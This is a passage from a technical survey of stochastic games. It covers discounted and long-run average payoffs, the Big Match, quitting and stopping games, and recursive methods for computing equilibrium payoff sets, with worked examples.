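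The bound still limits what anyone can gain when there are more players or their interests are only partly opposed. Suppose the crews play an equilibrium of the 83-season game and then fish in any way they like. All their payoffs are between 0 and 6, so the later seasons can add less than 0.01 to the gain from deviating, and the plan is an epsilon-equilibrium of the infinite game for ε = 0.01. It need not be an epsilon-equilibrium after every history, because the plan is arbitrary from season 84 onwards. If payoffs can also be negative, the possible gain doubles, as in the bound that *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* gives for two strategies that agree for k stages.

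The number of stages grows only slowly as ε shrinks, but roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1. The discount factor 0.999999 takes only seven digits to write, but with R = 1 and ε = 0.01 the bound is about 18 million stages. Value iteration therefore approximately solves zero-sum games in polynomial time if γ is fixed, but not if γ is part of the input and may be very close to 1. At γ = 1 the bound no longer applies, and games judged by their long-run average payoff need different methods.

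### Games with rational solutions

For some classes of game, rational inputs always lead to a rational solution, so an algorithm can find it exactly. The simplest has one player who controls all the transitions. Suppose the next state depends only on the current state and player 2's action b. To guarantee v(s), player 1 needs probabilities xₐ(s) such that, for every b,

Σₐ xₐ(s) · r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b) · v(s′) ≥ v(s).

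In a general game, P also depends on a, so the inequality contains products of two unknowns, xₐ(s) · v(s′). Here P does not depend on a, and player 1's probabilities add up to 1, so those products vanish. All the inequalities are then linear, and a single linear program that maximises the sum of the v(s) solves every state at once. No v that satisfies the inequalities can exceed the true values. Any such v satisfies v ≤ Tv, and raising a guess never lowers the result of T, so applying T repeatedly never lowers v as it converges to the true values.

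Raghavan's example has two states. In both, player 2's first column leads to state 1 and the second to state 2. The payoffs to player 1 are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, row 1 | 3 | 4 |
| State 1, row 2 | 7 | 0 |
| State 2, row 1 | 4 | 1 |
| State 2, row 2 | 0 | 5 |

With γ = 0.9, state 1 is worth 30.5 and state 2 is worth 29.5. Player 2 chooses each column with probability ½ in both states. Player 1 chooses the first row with probability 79/80 in state 1 and 41/80 in state 2. If only the current payoffs mattered, player 1's probabilities would be 7/8 and 5/8. Player 1 can't influence the next state but has to allow for player 2's preference for state 2, where player 2 pays less. In the √17 game, both players affect the transition, because play continues only if player 1 chooses Top and player 2 chooses Left.

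Zero-sum games with perfect information also have rational solutions, because their players have optimal stationary strategies that don't randomise, and once those are fixed, the values solve a system of linear equations. Rational solutions also exist for zero-sum games in which one player controls the transitions in some states and the other controls them in the rest, and for two-player general-sum games in which one player controls all the transitions.

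Raghavan's list also includes general-sum games with perfect information, where only one player moves in each state. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, proved that every such game with two players and rational inputs has a rational stationary equilibrium. But they constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational.

### More players, and interests that are not opposed

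A table in a general-sum game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so an operator like Shapley's has no single value to return. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, nevertheless proved in the same Hiroshima University journal that stationary equilibria exist for any number of players. Fink had in mind firms competing for a market, whose decisions in one period affect the competition they face in the next. He allowed each player a different discount factor.

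Fink's proof uses a fixed point in the space of strategies instead of values. Let x be any choice of stationary strategies, one for each player. If the other players follow x, player i faces a Markov decision process. The operator for this process takes the maximum over player i's actions instead of the value of a matrix game, and it is a contraction for the same reason as before. Its unique fixed point gives the best payoff uᵢ(s) that player i can attain from each state s.

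Let φ(x) contain every set of strategies y in which each player, in each state, chooses what is best against x, counting the immediate payoff and the discounted uᵢ of the next state. If x belongs to φ(x), everyone is playing a best reply. Adding up the stages as in the zero-sum proof shows that even a strategy that uses the whole history can't do better. Such an x is therefore an equilibrium from every state, so it is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

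The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 that such points exist under fairly mild conditions. His theorem concerns a rule φ that assigns a subset of a set to each point in that set. The set must be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its points. If every φ(x) is non-empty and convex, and the graph of φ is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points, then some x lies in its own φ(x). Stationary strategies are lists of probabilities, so they form a suitable set. Each φ(x) is non-empty because every player has a best action in every state, and convex because any mixture of best actions is also best. The graph is closed because the payoffs uᵢ change continuously with x, which Fink derives from the contraction property.

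Takahashi applied a more general fixed-point theorem to values and strategies together. His players may choose from infinitely many actions, such as any price in an interval. Payoffs and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the actions, and the probability of stopping must never fall below some positive number. He notes that his proof is closely related to Fink's. Fink's result also covers countably many states if payoffs are bounded. In *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, Mertens and Parthasarathy later proved that subgame-perfect equilibria exist with uncountably many states if the transitions satisfy a strong continuity condition.

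These theorems guarantee less than Shapley's, partly because equilibrium payoffs need not be unique. In one table from the previous section, two players get (4, 1) if both choose A, (1, 4) if both choose B and nothing otherwise. If they repeat this game forever with γ = 0.9, playing any one of the table's three equilibria in every round is a stationary equilibrium. The discounted payoffs are (40, 10), (10, 40) and (8, 8).

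Iteration may also fail to converge. Sorin points out that general-sum games lack the monotonicity of Shapley's operator, under which raising a guess never lowers a value. The following one-state game shows what can go wrong. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1, and the game ends | 1, 0, and the game ends |
| Bottom | 2, 0, and the players play again with probability ½ | 0, 1, and the players play again with probability ½ |

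If player 1 expects to get w from playing again, the payoffs from Bottom are 2 + w/2 and w/2. Bottom is better than Top against both columns if w is more than 2, and worse against both if w is less than 2. Player 2's best reply is Left to Top and Right to Bottom.

If the first guess is w = 0, player 1 chooses Top, player 2 chooses Left, and player 1 gets 3. With w = 3, player 1 switches to Bottom, player 2 switches to Right, and player 1 gets only 1.5. With w = 1.5, player 1 returns to Top and gets 3 again. The guesses then alternate between 3 and 1.5 forever, although the table has only one equilibrium in every round. A higher expected future payoff makes player 1 worse off because it changes what player 2 does.

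The game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, and Fink's theorem guarantees that at least one exists. In it, both players choose each action with probability ½, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 2/3. Player 1 is then indifferent between Top and Bottom. Iteration jumps back and forth across this point because the equilibrium of the table changes abruptly when w passes 2.

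Kakutani's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and the PPAD-completeness result of Deng and colleagues makes a fast general method unlikely, even for approximating it. Adjusting strategies step by step instead of values does not solve the problem in general. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no dynamics meeting a minimal set of requirements can converge to Nash equilibria in every game, even if each game is a single table played once.

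## Games judged by their long-run average or by when they stop, 1957 to 2026

With a discount factor below 1, an algorithm can cut the history tree at some depth and lose almost nothing. But some players have no reason to discount. Two firms that reset their prices every minute, for example, care about average profit over years. If the average is taken over infinitely many stages, the first million contribute nothing to it, so the payoffs that determine it all come after any depth at which the algorithm could cut the tree.

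One way around this is to solve the discounted game and let γ approach 1. If payoffs are again multiplied by 1 − γ, the values of zero-sum games converge, but the strategies can converge to something worthless, even in a game with only four outcomes.

### The Big Match

Gillette introduced this game in 1957. Every day player 2 secretly chooses Left or Right, while player 1 either waits or commits. Player 2 pays player 1:

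| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 today, and they play again | 1 today, and they play again |
| Commit | 1 every day from now on | 0 every day from now on |

Player 1 can bet on Right for one day by waiting, or bet on Left by committing, which is possible only once and has a permanent result.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to ½ by tossing a coin every day, which makes the expected payoff ½ each day whatever player 1 does. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) gives a short proof that player 2 can't do better. For any strategy of player 2, let qₜ be the probability of Left on day t if player 1 has always waited. If qₜ never exceeds ½, player 1 waits forever and expects at least ½ every day. Otherwise player 1 waits until the first day qₜ exceeds ½ and commits that day.

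That reply requires knowing player 2's strategy. In the discounted game, player 1 can guarantee ½ without that knowledge. The optimal strategy is to commit each day with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 1 per cent for γ = 0.99. This probability shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so in the limit player 1 waits forever and earns nothing against a player 2 who always chooses Left.

Committing with the same positive probability every day is no better, since player 2 can choose Right until player 1 commits, which leaves player 1 with 0. Varying the probability with the date doesn't help either. If player 1 is certain to commit eventually, Right every day still works. If not, there is a day after which the chance that player 1 will still commit is tiny, and player 2 can choose Right until that day and Left afterwards.

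In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy that works, and Renault describes a version of it. Player 1 keeps a score N, which starts at a whole number M, rises by 1 when player 2 chooses Right, and falls by 1 when player 2 chooses Left. On each day, player 1 commits with probability 1/(N + 1)². After many Rights, player 1 has earned a lot by waiting and can be cautious. After many Lefts, player 1 has earned little, but player 2 has taken a large risk.

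To see why this works, attach the number N/(2(N + 1)) to a score of N. This is slightly less than ½. Count a commitment as 1 if it hits Left and 0 if it hits Right. For N ≥ 1, the average of the next day's numbers is

- after Left: p · 1 + (1 − p) · (N − 1)/(2N) = N/(2(N + 1)),
- after Right: p · 0 + (1 − p) · (N + 1)/(2(N + 2)) = N/(2(N + 1)).

Player 2's choice does not affect the average. When N = 0, player 1 commits for certain, and both possible results are at least 0. So on every day, the probability that player 1 has committed successfully, plus half the probability that player 1 is still waiting, is at least M/(2(M + 1)).

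Player 1 also gets enough points while waiting. The score never drops below 0 during that time, so Lefts never outnumber Rights by more than M, and waiting gives at least half a point per day, minus M/2 points in total. Over n days, the expected average payoff is at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n). With M = 99, player 1 is guaranteed an expected average of at least 0.49 over any period of 9,900 days or more. A large enough M brings the guarantee as close to ½ as player 1 likes.

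The value of the Big Match is ½, but player 1 has only approximately optimal strategies, because none guarantees exactly ½. A strategy that never commits earns 0 if player 2 always plays Left. If a strategy sometimes commits, take a shortest sequence of Lefts and Rights after which it commits with some probability p > 0. Player 2 can play that sequence without player 1 committing earlier, choose Right on the next day, and toss coins from then on. Player 1's long-run average is then (1 − p)/2.

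*The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* describes the same game as one of hiding pebbles. It notes that player 1's strategies are worthless if they use only the current stage number or only a finite memory. Player 1 can play nearly optimally by using both, even with only two memory states.

### One strategy for every long horizon

Player 1's strategy in the Big Match is the same for every sufficiently long game. A game has uniform value v if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures v to within ε in all sufficiently long games. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. The same strategies are nearly optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

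Their proof builds on Bewley and Kohlberg's 1976 result that, for small λ = 1 − γ, the discounted value of each state is a power series in λ^(1/K) for some whole number K. The values therefore converge without oscillating as λ shrinks. In one of the games from the previous section, the value was 1/(1 + √λ), so K = 2.

The Big Match illustrates Mertens and Neyman's idea. The discounted game with λ = 1/(N(N + 2)) has an optimal strategy that commits with probability λ/(1 + λ), which equals 1/(N + 1)². So player 1 is always playing an optimal discounted strategy, but with a λ that depends on the score. In a general game, the score measures how far past payoffs have run ahead of the value of the states visited. Player 1 uses a smaller λ, meaning more patience, when the score is high and a larger λ when it is low.

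Shapley's equation explains why this works. With optimal play, λ times today's payoff plus 1 − λ times tomorrow's value is on average at least today's value. If today's payoff falls short of tomorrow's value by d, the value of the state must rise by at least λd on average. Low payoffs therefore tend to come with moves to better states, which can't continue indefinitely because values are bounded. Changing λ also changes the values player 1 uses, but Bewley and Kohlberg's series implies that the total effect of these changes is small.

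The guarantee depends on averaging payoffs from the first day. Neyman considers more general ways of averaging an infinite stream of payoffs, requiring only that a shift by one day leaves the average unchanged. Such an average can use ever longer windows that start ever later. Against the score strategy, player 2 could choose Right for a very long time before a window begins and then Left throughout it. By then the score is so high that player 1 almost never commits, and the earlier winnings don't count. Neyman constructs one average of this type under which player 1 can't guarantee more than 0 and player 2 still can't guarantee less than ½, so the Big Match has no value under it.

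Players don't need history-dependent strategies in several classes of game. Both players have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average if they take turns, if one of them controls all the transitions, or if every pair of stationary strategies keeps returning to the same set of states.

### Computing the long-run value

Value iteration on a discounted game approximates the long-run value when γ is close to 1, but γ may have to be extremely close. If the discounted value is 1/(1 + √λ), where λ = 1 − γ, an error of 0.01 requires λ of about 0.0001. If the first term after the limit in the value's series is instead of order λ^(1/10), the same error requires λ of around 10⁻²⁰. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

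Hansen, Koucký and colleagues published a better algorithm for simultaneous-move games in 2011. For any fixed number of states, its running time is polynomial in the number of actions. According to Attia and Oliu-Barton's *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2019), the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of states. They found a way to reduce this dependence.

Attia and Oliu-Barton replace the stochastic game with one large table. If both players use stationary strategies, the discounted payoff from the starting state solves a system of linear equations, so Cramer's rule gives it as a ratio of two determinants, D₁/D₀. Each row of the table is a pure stationary strategy of player 1, each column is one of player 2's, and the entry is D₁ − z · D₀, where z is a guess at the game's value. Since D₀ is positive, an entry is positive exactly when that pair of strategies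 gives player 1 more than z.

The value of the table falls as z rises, and it is zero exactly when z is the discounted value of the game, v. The proof uses player 1's optimal stationary strategy, which earns at least v against any strategy of player 2, so D₁ − v · D₀ is never negative. Each row of the determinants depends linearly on what the players do in a single state, so player 1 can get the same guarantee in the table by mixing over its rows. The table's value at z = v is therefore at least zero, and the same argument for player 2 shows that it is at most zero.

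In the Big Match, only the state in which play continues offers a choice, so the table has two rows and two columns:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −λ³z | λ³(1 − z) |
| Commit | λ²(1 − z) | −λ²z |

For z between 0 and 1, its value is λ³(1 − 2z)/(1 + λ), which is zero at z = ½ for every λ. To find the long-run value, Attia and Oliu-Barton divide by λ raised to the number of states and let λ go to zero. There are three states here because the two permanent outcomes count as states, so the limit is 1 − 2z. The long-run value is the point where this limit changes sign, z = ½.

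The algorithm repeatedly halves an interval that contains the value. In each round, it uses a linear program to compute the sign at the midpoint z, then keeps the half that contains the value, which adds one binary digit. It does not need to take a limit, because Oliu-Barton found an explicit λ small enough to give the right sign. The running time is polynomial in the size of the table and the number of digits, but with two actions per player in each of 20 states, the table has about a million rows and a million columns. The running time is therefore exponential in the number of states, although no longer doubly exponential, and in 2019 this was the fastest known method. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave the first polynomial algorithm for turn-based games with long-run average payoffs.

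### Two players whose interests differ

Fink's existence proof used the fact that discounted payoffs change continuously with the strategies. Long-run averages can jump, so fixed-point theorems don't apply to them. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020) names this discontinuity as the main difficulty in proving that equilibria exist. In the Big Match, for example, if player 2 always chooses Left and player 1 commits with probability p each day, the long-run average is 1 for every p > 0 and 0 for p = 0.

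Vrieze and Thuijsman avoided the problem in 1989 for two-player absorbing games, in which play can leave only one state and then stays in the state it reaches. They took stationary equilibria of the discounted games, let γ approach 1, and used the limit to construct a long-run equilibrium, adding threats where necessary.

In two papers published in 2000, Nicolas Vieille extended the result to all two-player stochastic games with finitely many states and actions. For every ε > 0, such a game has a pair of strategies that is an ε-equilibrium whenever the game lasts long enough. Players are deterred from departing from the plan by threats that rely on Mertens and Neyman's theorem. If one player visibly departs, the other ignores their own payoff and holds the deviator down to the value of the resulting zero-sum game. A plan is therefore safe if each player can always expect at least that much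 from following it and departures can be detected from the history of play.

Vieille's first paper removes the parts of the game in which such a plan is available. Roughly, if the players can remain in some set of states forever and both earn at least their punishment level, the proof replaces that set with a final state with the same payoffs. The result is a recursive game, in which all payoffs are zero until play reaches a final state. The second paper finds approximate equilibria in these recursive games, where payoffs depend only on whether play ends and in which final state.

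### Quitting games

Solan and Vieille studied the simplest games of this type in 2001. In a quitting game, each player has two actions at every stage, continue and quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit at that stage. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0.

With three players, stationary strategies may already fail to give an equilibrium. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze gave an example in 1997 in which the players can be pictured sitting in a circle. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player clockwise gets 3 and the remaining player gets 0. If two quit together, the one immediately clockwise from the other gets 0, and the remaining two players get 1 each. If all three quit together, they all get 0.

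This game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, but it has an equilibrium in which the players take turns quitting with probability ½. Player 1 does so at the first stage, player 2 at the second, player 3 at the third, then player 1 again, and so on. The player whose turn it is expects a payoff of 1 from either quitting or continuing, and so is willing to randomize. The next player expects 2 and the remaining player 1, and neither gains by quitting out of turn. The strategies depend on the stage even though the state never changes.

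Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game, including every three-player quitting game, has approximate equilibria. According to *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017), every three-player quitting game has an approximate equilibrium of one of two simple forms: a stationary one, or one where at most one player at a time quits with positive probability. For more players, Solan and Vieille proved that subgame-perfect approximate equilibria exist under certain conditions on the payoffs, as *ε-Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2011) notes. They also found a four-player game that has approximate equilibria, but none of either simple form.

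### Stopping games and Ramsey's theorem

In a stopping game, the payoffs for stopping change over time and can depend on chance events that everyone observes, such as changes in a share price. Until someone stops, the history consists only of those events, so the game is an infinite event tree in which players can stop at every node.

Shmaya and Solan proved in 2004 that every two-player stopping game in discrete time has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, provided that the payoffs are integrable, which requires extremely large payoffs to be rare enough. Their method is easiest to follow when the game involves no chance and the payoffs at each stage are known in advance.

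Each pair of stages k < l defines a game that starts at stage k and jumps back to k if nobody has stopped before l. Backward induction requires a payoff for reaching stage l, which here is the payoff from starting the game again. The block from k to l is therefore a finite game that refers to itself, and it has an approximate equilibrium. The colour of the pair (k, l) is this equilibrium's payoffs, rounded to the nearest multiple of some small δ, and there are only finitely many colours.

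By a theorem that Frank Ramsey published in 1930, if every pair of whole numbers has one of finitely many colours, there is an infinite set of whole numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. So there are stages k₁ < k₂ < k₃ and so on such that the blocks between them all have nearly the same equilibrium payoffs, c. The players use the equilibrium of the first block, then that of the second, and so on. Each block's equilibrium was computed as if play restarted, with payoffs c, when nobody stopped. Play actually moves to the next block, which is also worth about c, so the strategies are still nearly best replies. The stages before k₁ form a finite tree, which backward induction solves.

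With chance events, the cutting points must depend on what the players have observed, and each block becomes a finite tree. Shmaya and Solan proved a version of Ramsey's theorem for this case, showing that the cutting points can be chosen so that the payoffs of successive trees agree with probability close to 1.

The small errors in each block could add up over infinitely many blocks. If each block ends the game with probability at least p, the players go through at most about 1/p blocks on average, and the total error stays small. The proof therefore requires equilibria whose stopping probability has a positive lower bound. Where there are none, two-player games have a simpler equilibrium in which one player stops with a small probability whenever that player's payoff from stopping alone is at its maximum.

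Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz extended the method in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (November 2026), proving that every three-player stopping game in discrete time has approximate equilibria. For more players, their proof needs a condition on the chance events, which holds, for example, if everyone sees a fair coin toss at every stage. The players can then use the coins to coordinate whose turn it is to stop with a small probability. The results require discrete time, since some three-player stopping games in continuous time have no approximate equilibrium.

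### Three or more players

As of December 2026, nobody knows whether every stochastic game with three or more players and finitely many states and actions has an approximate equilibrium when payoffs are long-run averages. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls this a foundational open problem. Approximate equilibria are known to exist in three-player absorbing games, games with perfect information, and games in which each player controls a separate component of the state. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) adds another class of absorbing games. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has an approximate equilibrium if a mediator can send the players private recommendations at each stage.

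The question is open even for games in which each player only wants to reach some target state, according to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Four-player quitting games were unsettled in 2017. The theorem by Simon and colleagues doesn't cover them, because quitting games have no chance events that the players could use to coordinate.

Despite its title, *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) does not answer the question, because it allows probabilities that add up correctly only over finitely many events. A player could then pick a whole number at random with every number equally likely, which no ordinary randomising device can do.

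### An infinite tree with no subgame-perfect solution

The equilibria in all these results may rely on empty threats. In a finite tree with perfect information, backward induction always finds an equilibrium without such threats. János Flesch and co-authors showed in 2014 that an infinite tree may not have even a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for small ε.

A game with a token shows how this can happen. Whoever holds the token either keeps it for another stage or hands it to the other player. If player 1 eventually keeps it forever, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 2. If player 2 eventually keeps it forever, player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 1. If the token changes hands forever, both get 0.

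Suppose the game had a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for a small ε, say 0.1. Player 2 can secure a payoff of 1 on any turn by keeping the token. If endless passing had positive probability, play could reach a history after which it was almost certain. On their next turn, player 2 would expect a payoff of about 0 and could gain more than ε by keeping the token, which contradicts the equilibrium. So someone eventually keeps the token with probability 1.

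Player 1 can guarantee −1 whenever holding the token. After player 2 hands it over, the probability that player 2 ends up with it forever is therefore at most ε, and player 2 can expect at least 2 − ε from handing it over. Keeping it gives only 1, so player 2 never keeps it forever, after any history. But if player 2 always returns the token eventually, player 1 can pass it on every time and get 0 instead of −1, which means the supposed equilibrium fails.

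Suppose player 1 always keeps the token and player 2 always hands it over. These strategies pass the one-deviation test, because if player 1 hands the token over once, it comes back and the payoff is still −1. Player 1 gains only by deviating infinitely many times, which is impossible in a finite tree. If the game stopped after a hundred moves, with payoffs that depended on who held the token at the end, player 1 would keep it at the last move and player 2 would hand it over. Backward induction then gives player 1 the token at the end, and the solution is the same for any finite number of moves. It fails in the infinite game because endless passing has its own payoff, which none of the finite trees contain.

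*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) credits Solan and Vieille with an earlier example of a milder failure, a 2003 game that has no exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the token game is changed so that keeping the token once ends it, with the same payoffs as before, it still has no exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, but player 2 can now make a credible threat by keeping the token with probability ε at each turn. This lowers player 2's payoff by at most ε, and it is enough to make player 1 keep the token, since passing it on forever would give player 1 −2. In the original game, keeping the token once doesn't commit player 2 to keeping it again.

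## Finding all equilibrium payoffs and the best one, 1986 to 2026

The two crews on the lake can earn 30 each by fishing lightly under the threat of retaliation, or about 19.1 each by always fishing heavily. Both plans are subgame-perfect, and so are many others. Finding how much a cartel could earn, or how badly a partnership could go, requires the whole set of equilibrium payoffs. Backward induction can't produce this set, because it keeps only one list of payoffs per node and the history tree of an endless game has no last nodes to start from.

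### Promises on the history tree

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti solved this problem for repeated games, which are stochastic games with one state. Their 1986 article dealt with firms that see the market price but not each other's output, and *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) developed the general method. The method is easiest to follow when the players see each other's actions, as in Abreu and Sannikov's *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (2014).

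Suppose two players repeat this table forever:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

As before, we multiply total payoffs by 1 − γ. Any plan consists of a joint action a for today and a pair of payoffs w = (w₁, w₂) that the players expect from tomorrow on. If g(a) is today's pair of payoffs, the plan is worth

v = (1 − γ) · g(a) + γ · w.

If the plan is subgame-perfect, so is the part that starts tomorrow, which means that w is itself an equilibrium payoff. It also has to deter deviations. Let hᵢ(a) be the most that player i could gain today by choosing another action, and let Pᵢ be player i's lowest equilibrium payoff, which is the harshest punishment the other player can credibly threaten. Player i has no reason to deviate if

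γ · (wᵢ − Pᵢ) ≥ (1 − γ) · hᵢ(a).

Any set W can take the place of the unknown set of equilibrium payoffs. B(W) then contains every v that satisfies both conditions for some joint action and some w in W, with Pᵢ as player i's lowest payoff in W. It also contains all mixtures of these payoffs, since the players can toss a public coin before each stage to choose between plans. A set W is self-generating if it is contained in B(W).

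Every payoff v in a bounded self-generating set W is an equilibrium payoff. The proof assigns a promised payoff from W to every node of the history tree, starting with v at the root. Because v is in B(W), some joint action today and some promise w for tomorrow deliver it. If the players choose that joint action, the next node's promise is w. If player i alone deviates, the next promise is the one in W that is worst for i. Both promises are in W, so the same construction works after every history. Nobody gains by a single deviation, and with discounting the one-deviation principle also holds in infinite trees, so the plan is subgame-perfect. W must be bounded because otherwise the players could postpone a promised payoff forever, replacing a payoff of 1 today with a promise of 1/γ tomorrow, then 1/γ² the day after, and so on.

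The set of equilibrium payoffs, V*, is therefore the largest bounded self-generating set. To compute it, the method starts with all mixtures of the payoffs in the table and applies B repeatedly. Applying B to a larger set never gives a smaller result, so the set in every round contains V*, and the sets shrink towards it. The method covers equilibria in which the players use the public coin but don't randomise privately.

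With γ = ½, the lowest payoff in the starting set is −1. But a player can always earn at least 0 today by defecting, so after one round the lowest payoff is ½ · 0 + ½ · (−1) = −½, then −¼, and so on towards 0. Each round removes threats that nobody could carry out. The limit is the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), which contains every mixture of the table's payoffs that gives both players at least 0. At (0, 1.5), player 2 defects today while player 1 cooperates, and both cooperate from tomorrow on. Player 1 gets exactly 0 from this, the same as from defecting today and being punished afterwards.

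With γ = ⅓, V* contains only (0, 0). A player who can gain 1 by defecting today needs a promise worth at least 2 from tomorrow on, but no mixture that gives the other player at least 0 is worth more than 1.5. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as the players become more patient. They also showed that, under certain conditions, every promise in an efficient equilibrium must be a corner of the set.

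### How many corners the set can have

A computer can store such a set as a list of its corners, but if the table has |A| joint actions, the list could have as many as |A|ⁿ⁺¹ corners after n rounds. Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin avoided this in 2003 by measuring how far the set extends in a fixed number of directions. Their method solves a linear program for each direction and joint action, and returns a set slightly larger than the true one.

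Abreu and Sannikov found that in a two-player game V* has at most 3|A| corners, however complicated the intermediate sets become. This is because if v is a corner, either the players repeat one joint action forever or at least one player is indifferent between following the plan and deviating. Suppose instead that both players strictly prefer to follow the plan. The payoff v is an average of g(a) and w, so it lies on the line between them. Moving the promise w slightly towards v keeps it inside V* and still deters deviations, and it moves the plan's payoff slightly past v, away from w. Then v lies between two other points of V* and can't be a corner, unless v, w and g(a) all coincide, in which case the players can repeat a forever.

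Each joint action therefore leads to at most four corners. If player 1 is indifferent, the promise lies on a vertical line, which crosses the boundary of a convex set at most twice. Player 2's indifference adds at most two more corners. A finer argument lowers the total limit to three. Abreu and Sannikov's algorithm keeps only these points in each round, and they proved that it still converges to V*.

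With three players, the line becomes a plane, and a plane can cut a solid in a figure with any number of corners. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov give an example in a supplement to their 2020 article on stochastic games. With γ = ½, only four joint actions can occur in equilibrium, with payoffs (4, 4, 4), (8, 8, 0), (8, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 8). A player who gets 0 today could get 3 by deviating. The lowest equilibrium payoff v for any player therefore satisfies v = ½ · 3 + ½ · v, so it is 3, and the player who gets 0 must be promised at least 6. The plane on which this promise is exactly 6 cuts several edges of the payoff set. Each cut produces a new corner, with edges that the plane cuts in the next round. Every round adds 12 corners, which cluster near points such as (5.62, 6.62, 3), and the true set has infinitely many corners.

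Noisy information also makes computation harder. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) adapts the recursion to games in which players see only a public signal. Its program handles up to three actions per player and four possible signals.

### One set for every state

In a stochastic game the promises have to depend on the next state, so the recursion needs one set of payoffs W(s) for each state s. A plan in state s is worth

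v = (1 − γ) · g(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′), with each w(s′) in W(s′).

Mertens and Parthasarathy started their existence proof from a recursion of this kind. They first treated every payoff between the largest loss and the largest gain as possible in every state. At each step, they kept only the equilibrium payoffs of today's game when tomorrow's payoffs come from the previous step's sets. *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* points out that one equilibrium of a repeated game is usually easy to find, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the one-period game forever. In a stochastic game, finding even one can be difficult.

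The supplement by Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov includes a game with a poor state and a rich state. The poor state uses the payoff table above, and the rich state adds 2 to every payoff. The state stays the same with probability ⅓ if the players choose the same action and ½ if they choose different actions. The discount factor is ⅔.

If both players always defect, each gets 8/11 from the poor state and 14/11 from the rich one, and no equilibrium gives a player less. If both always cooperate, the payoffs are 19/11 and 25/11. A player who defects in the rich state gets 4 today instead of 3. Each state then follows with probability ½, so the punishment of permanent defection is worth ½ · 8/11 + ½ · 14/11 = 1. The deviation is worth ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 1 = 2, which is less than 25/11 ≈ 2.27. Defecting in the poor state is also worse than cooperating, at 4/3 against 19/11 ≈ 1.73, so both players can cooperate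 forever in equilibrium.

Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, speed up the recursion by treating slack and binding incentives differently. They compute how far each set extends in some direction, for example the largest total payoff. If both players strictly prefer to follow the plan at the best point, tomorrow's promises must also be the best in that direction, since otherwise the players could improve them a little. The totals then solve one linear equation per state. In the example, with x for the poor state and y for the rich one, the equations are

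x = ⅓ · 2 + ⅔ · (⅓x + ⅔y) and y = ⅓ · 6 + ⅔ · (⅓y + ⅔x),

which give x = 38/11 and y = 50/11 at once, with no need for many rounds of approximation. Where a player is indifferent about deviating, these equations don't apply, and the algorithm takes the promise from the previous round's sets.

When player 1 gets slightly more weight, the best joint action changes first in the rich state, where player 1 now defects alone. Unequal actions make the current state more likely to continue, which is better for both players when that state is rich. The algorithm solved this game in 0.37 seconds. For a game with two states and three players, each of whom can contribute to a common fund, it took about 3 seconds, while the authors' version of the Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin method took 3 minutes and 38 seconds.

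*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) computes the limit of the equilibrium payoff sets as players become very patient (γ approaches 1). The algorithm requires this limit to be the same from every starting state, as it is when play keeps returning to all states whatever the players do. The players may observe each other's actions imperfectly.

### Finding just one equilibrium of a repeated game

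A repeated game usually has many equilibria, so finding one might be easier than in a game played once. By the folk theorem, if players are patient, any mixture of the table's payoffs that gives each player more than the others can hold them to is an equilibrium payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that, with discounting, this holds for subgame-perfect equilibria of all two-player games and of larger games that meet a condition on the payoffs.

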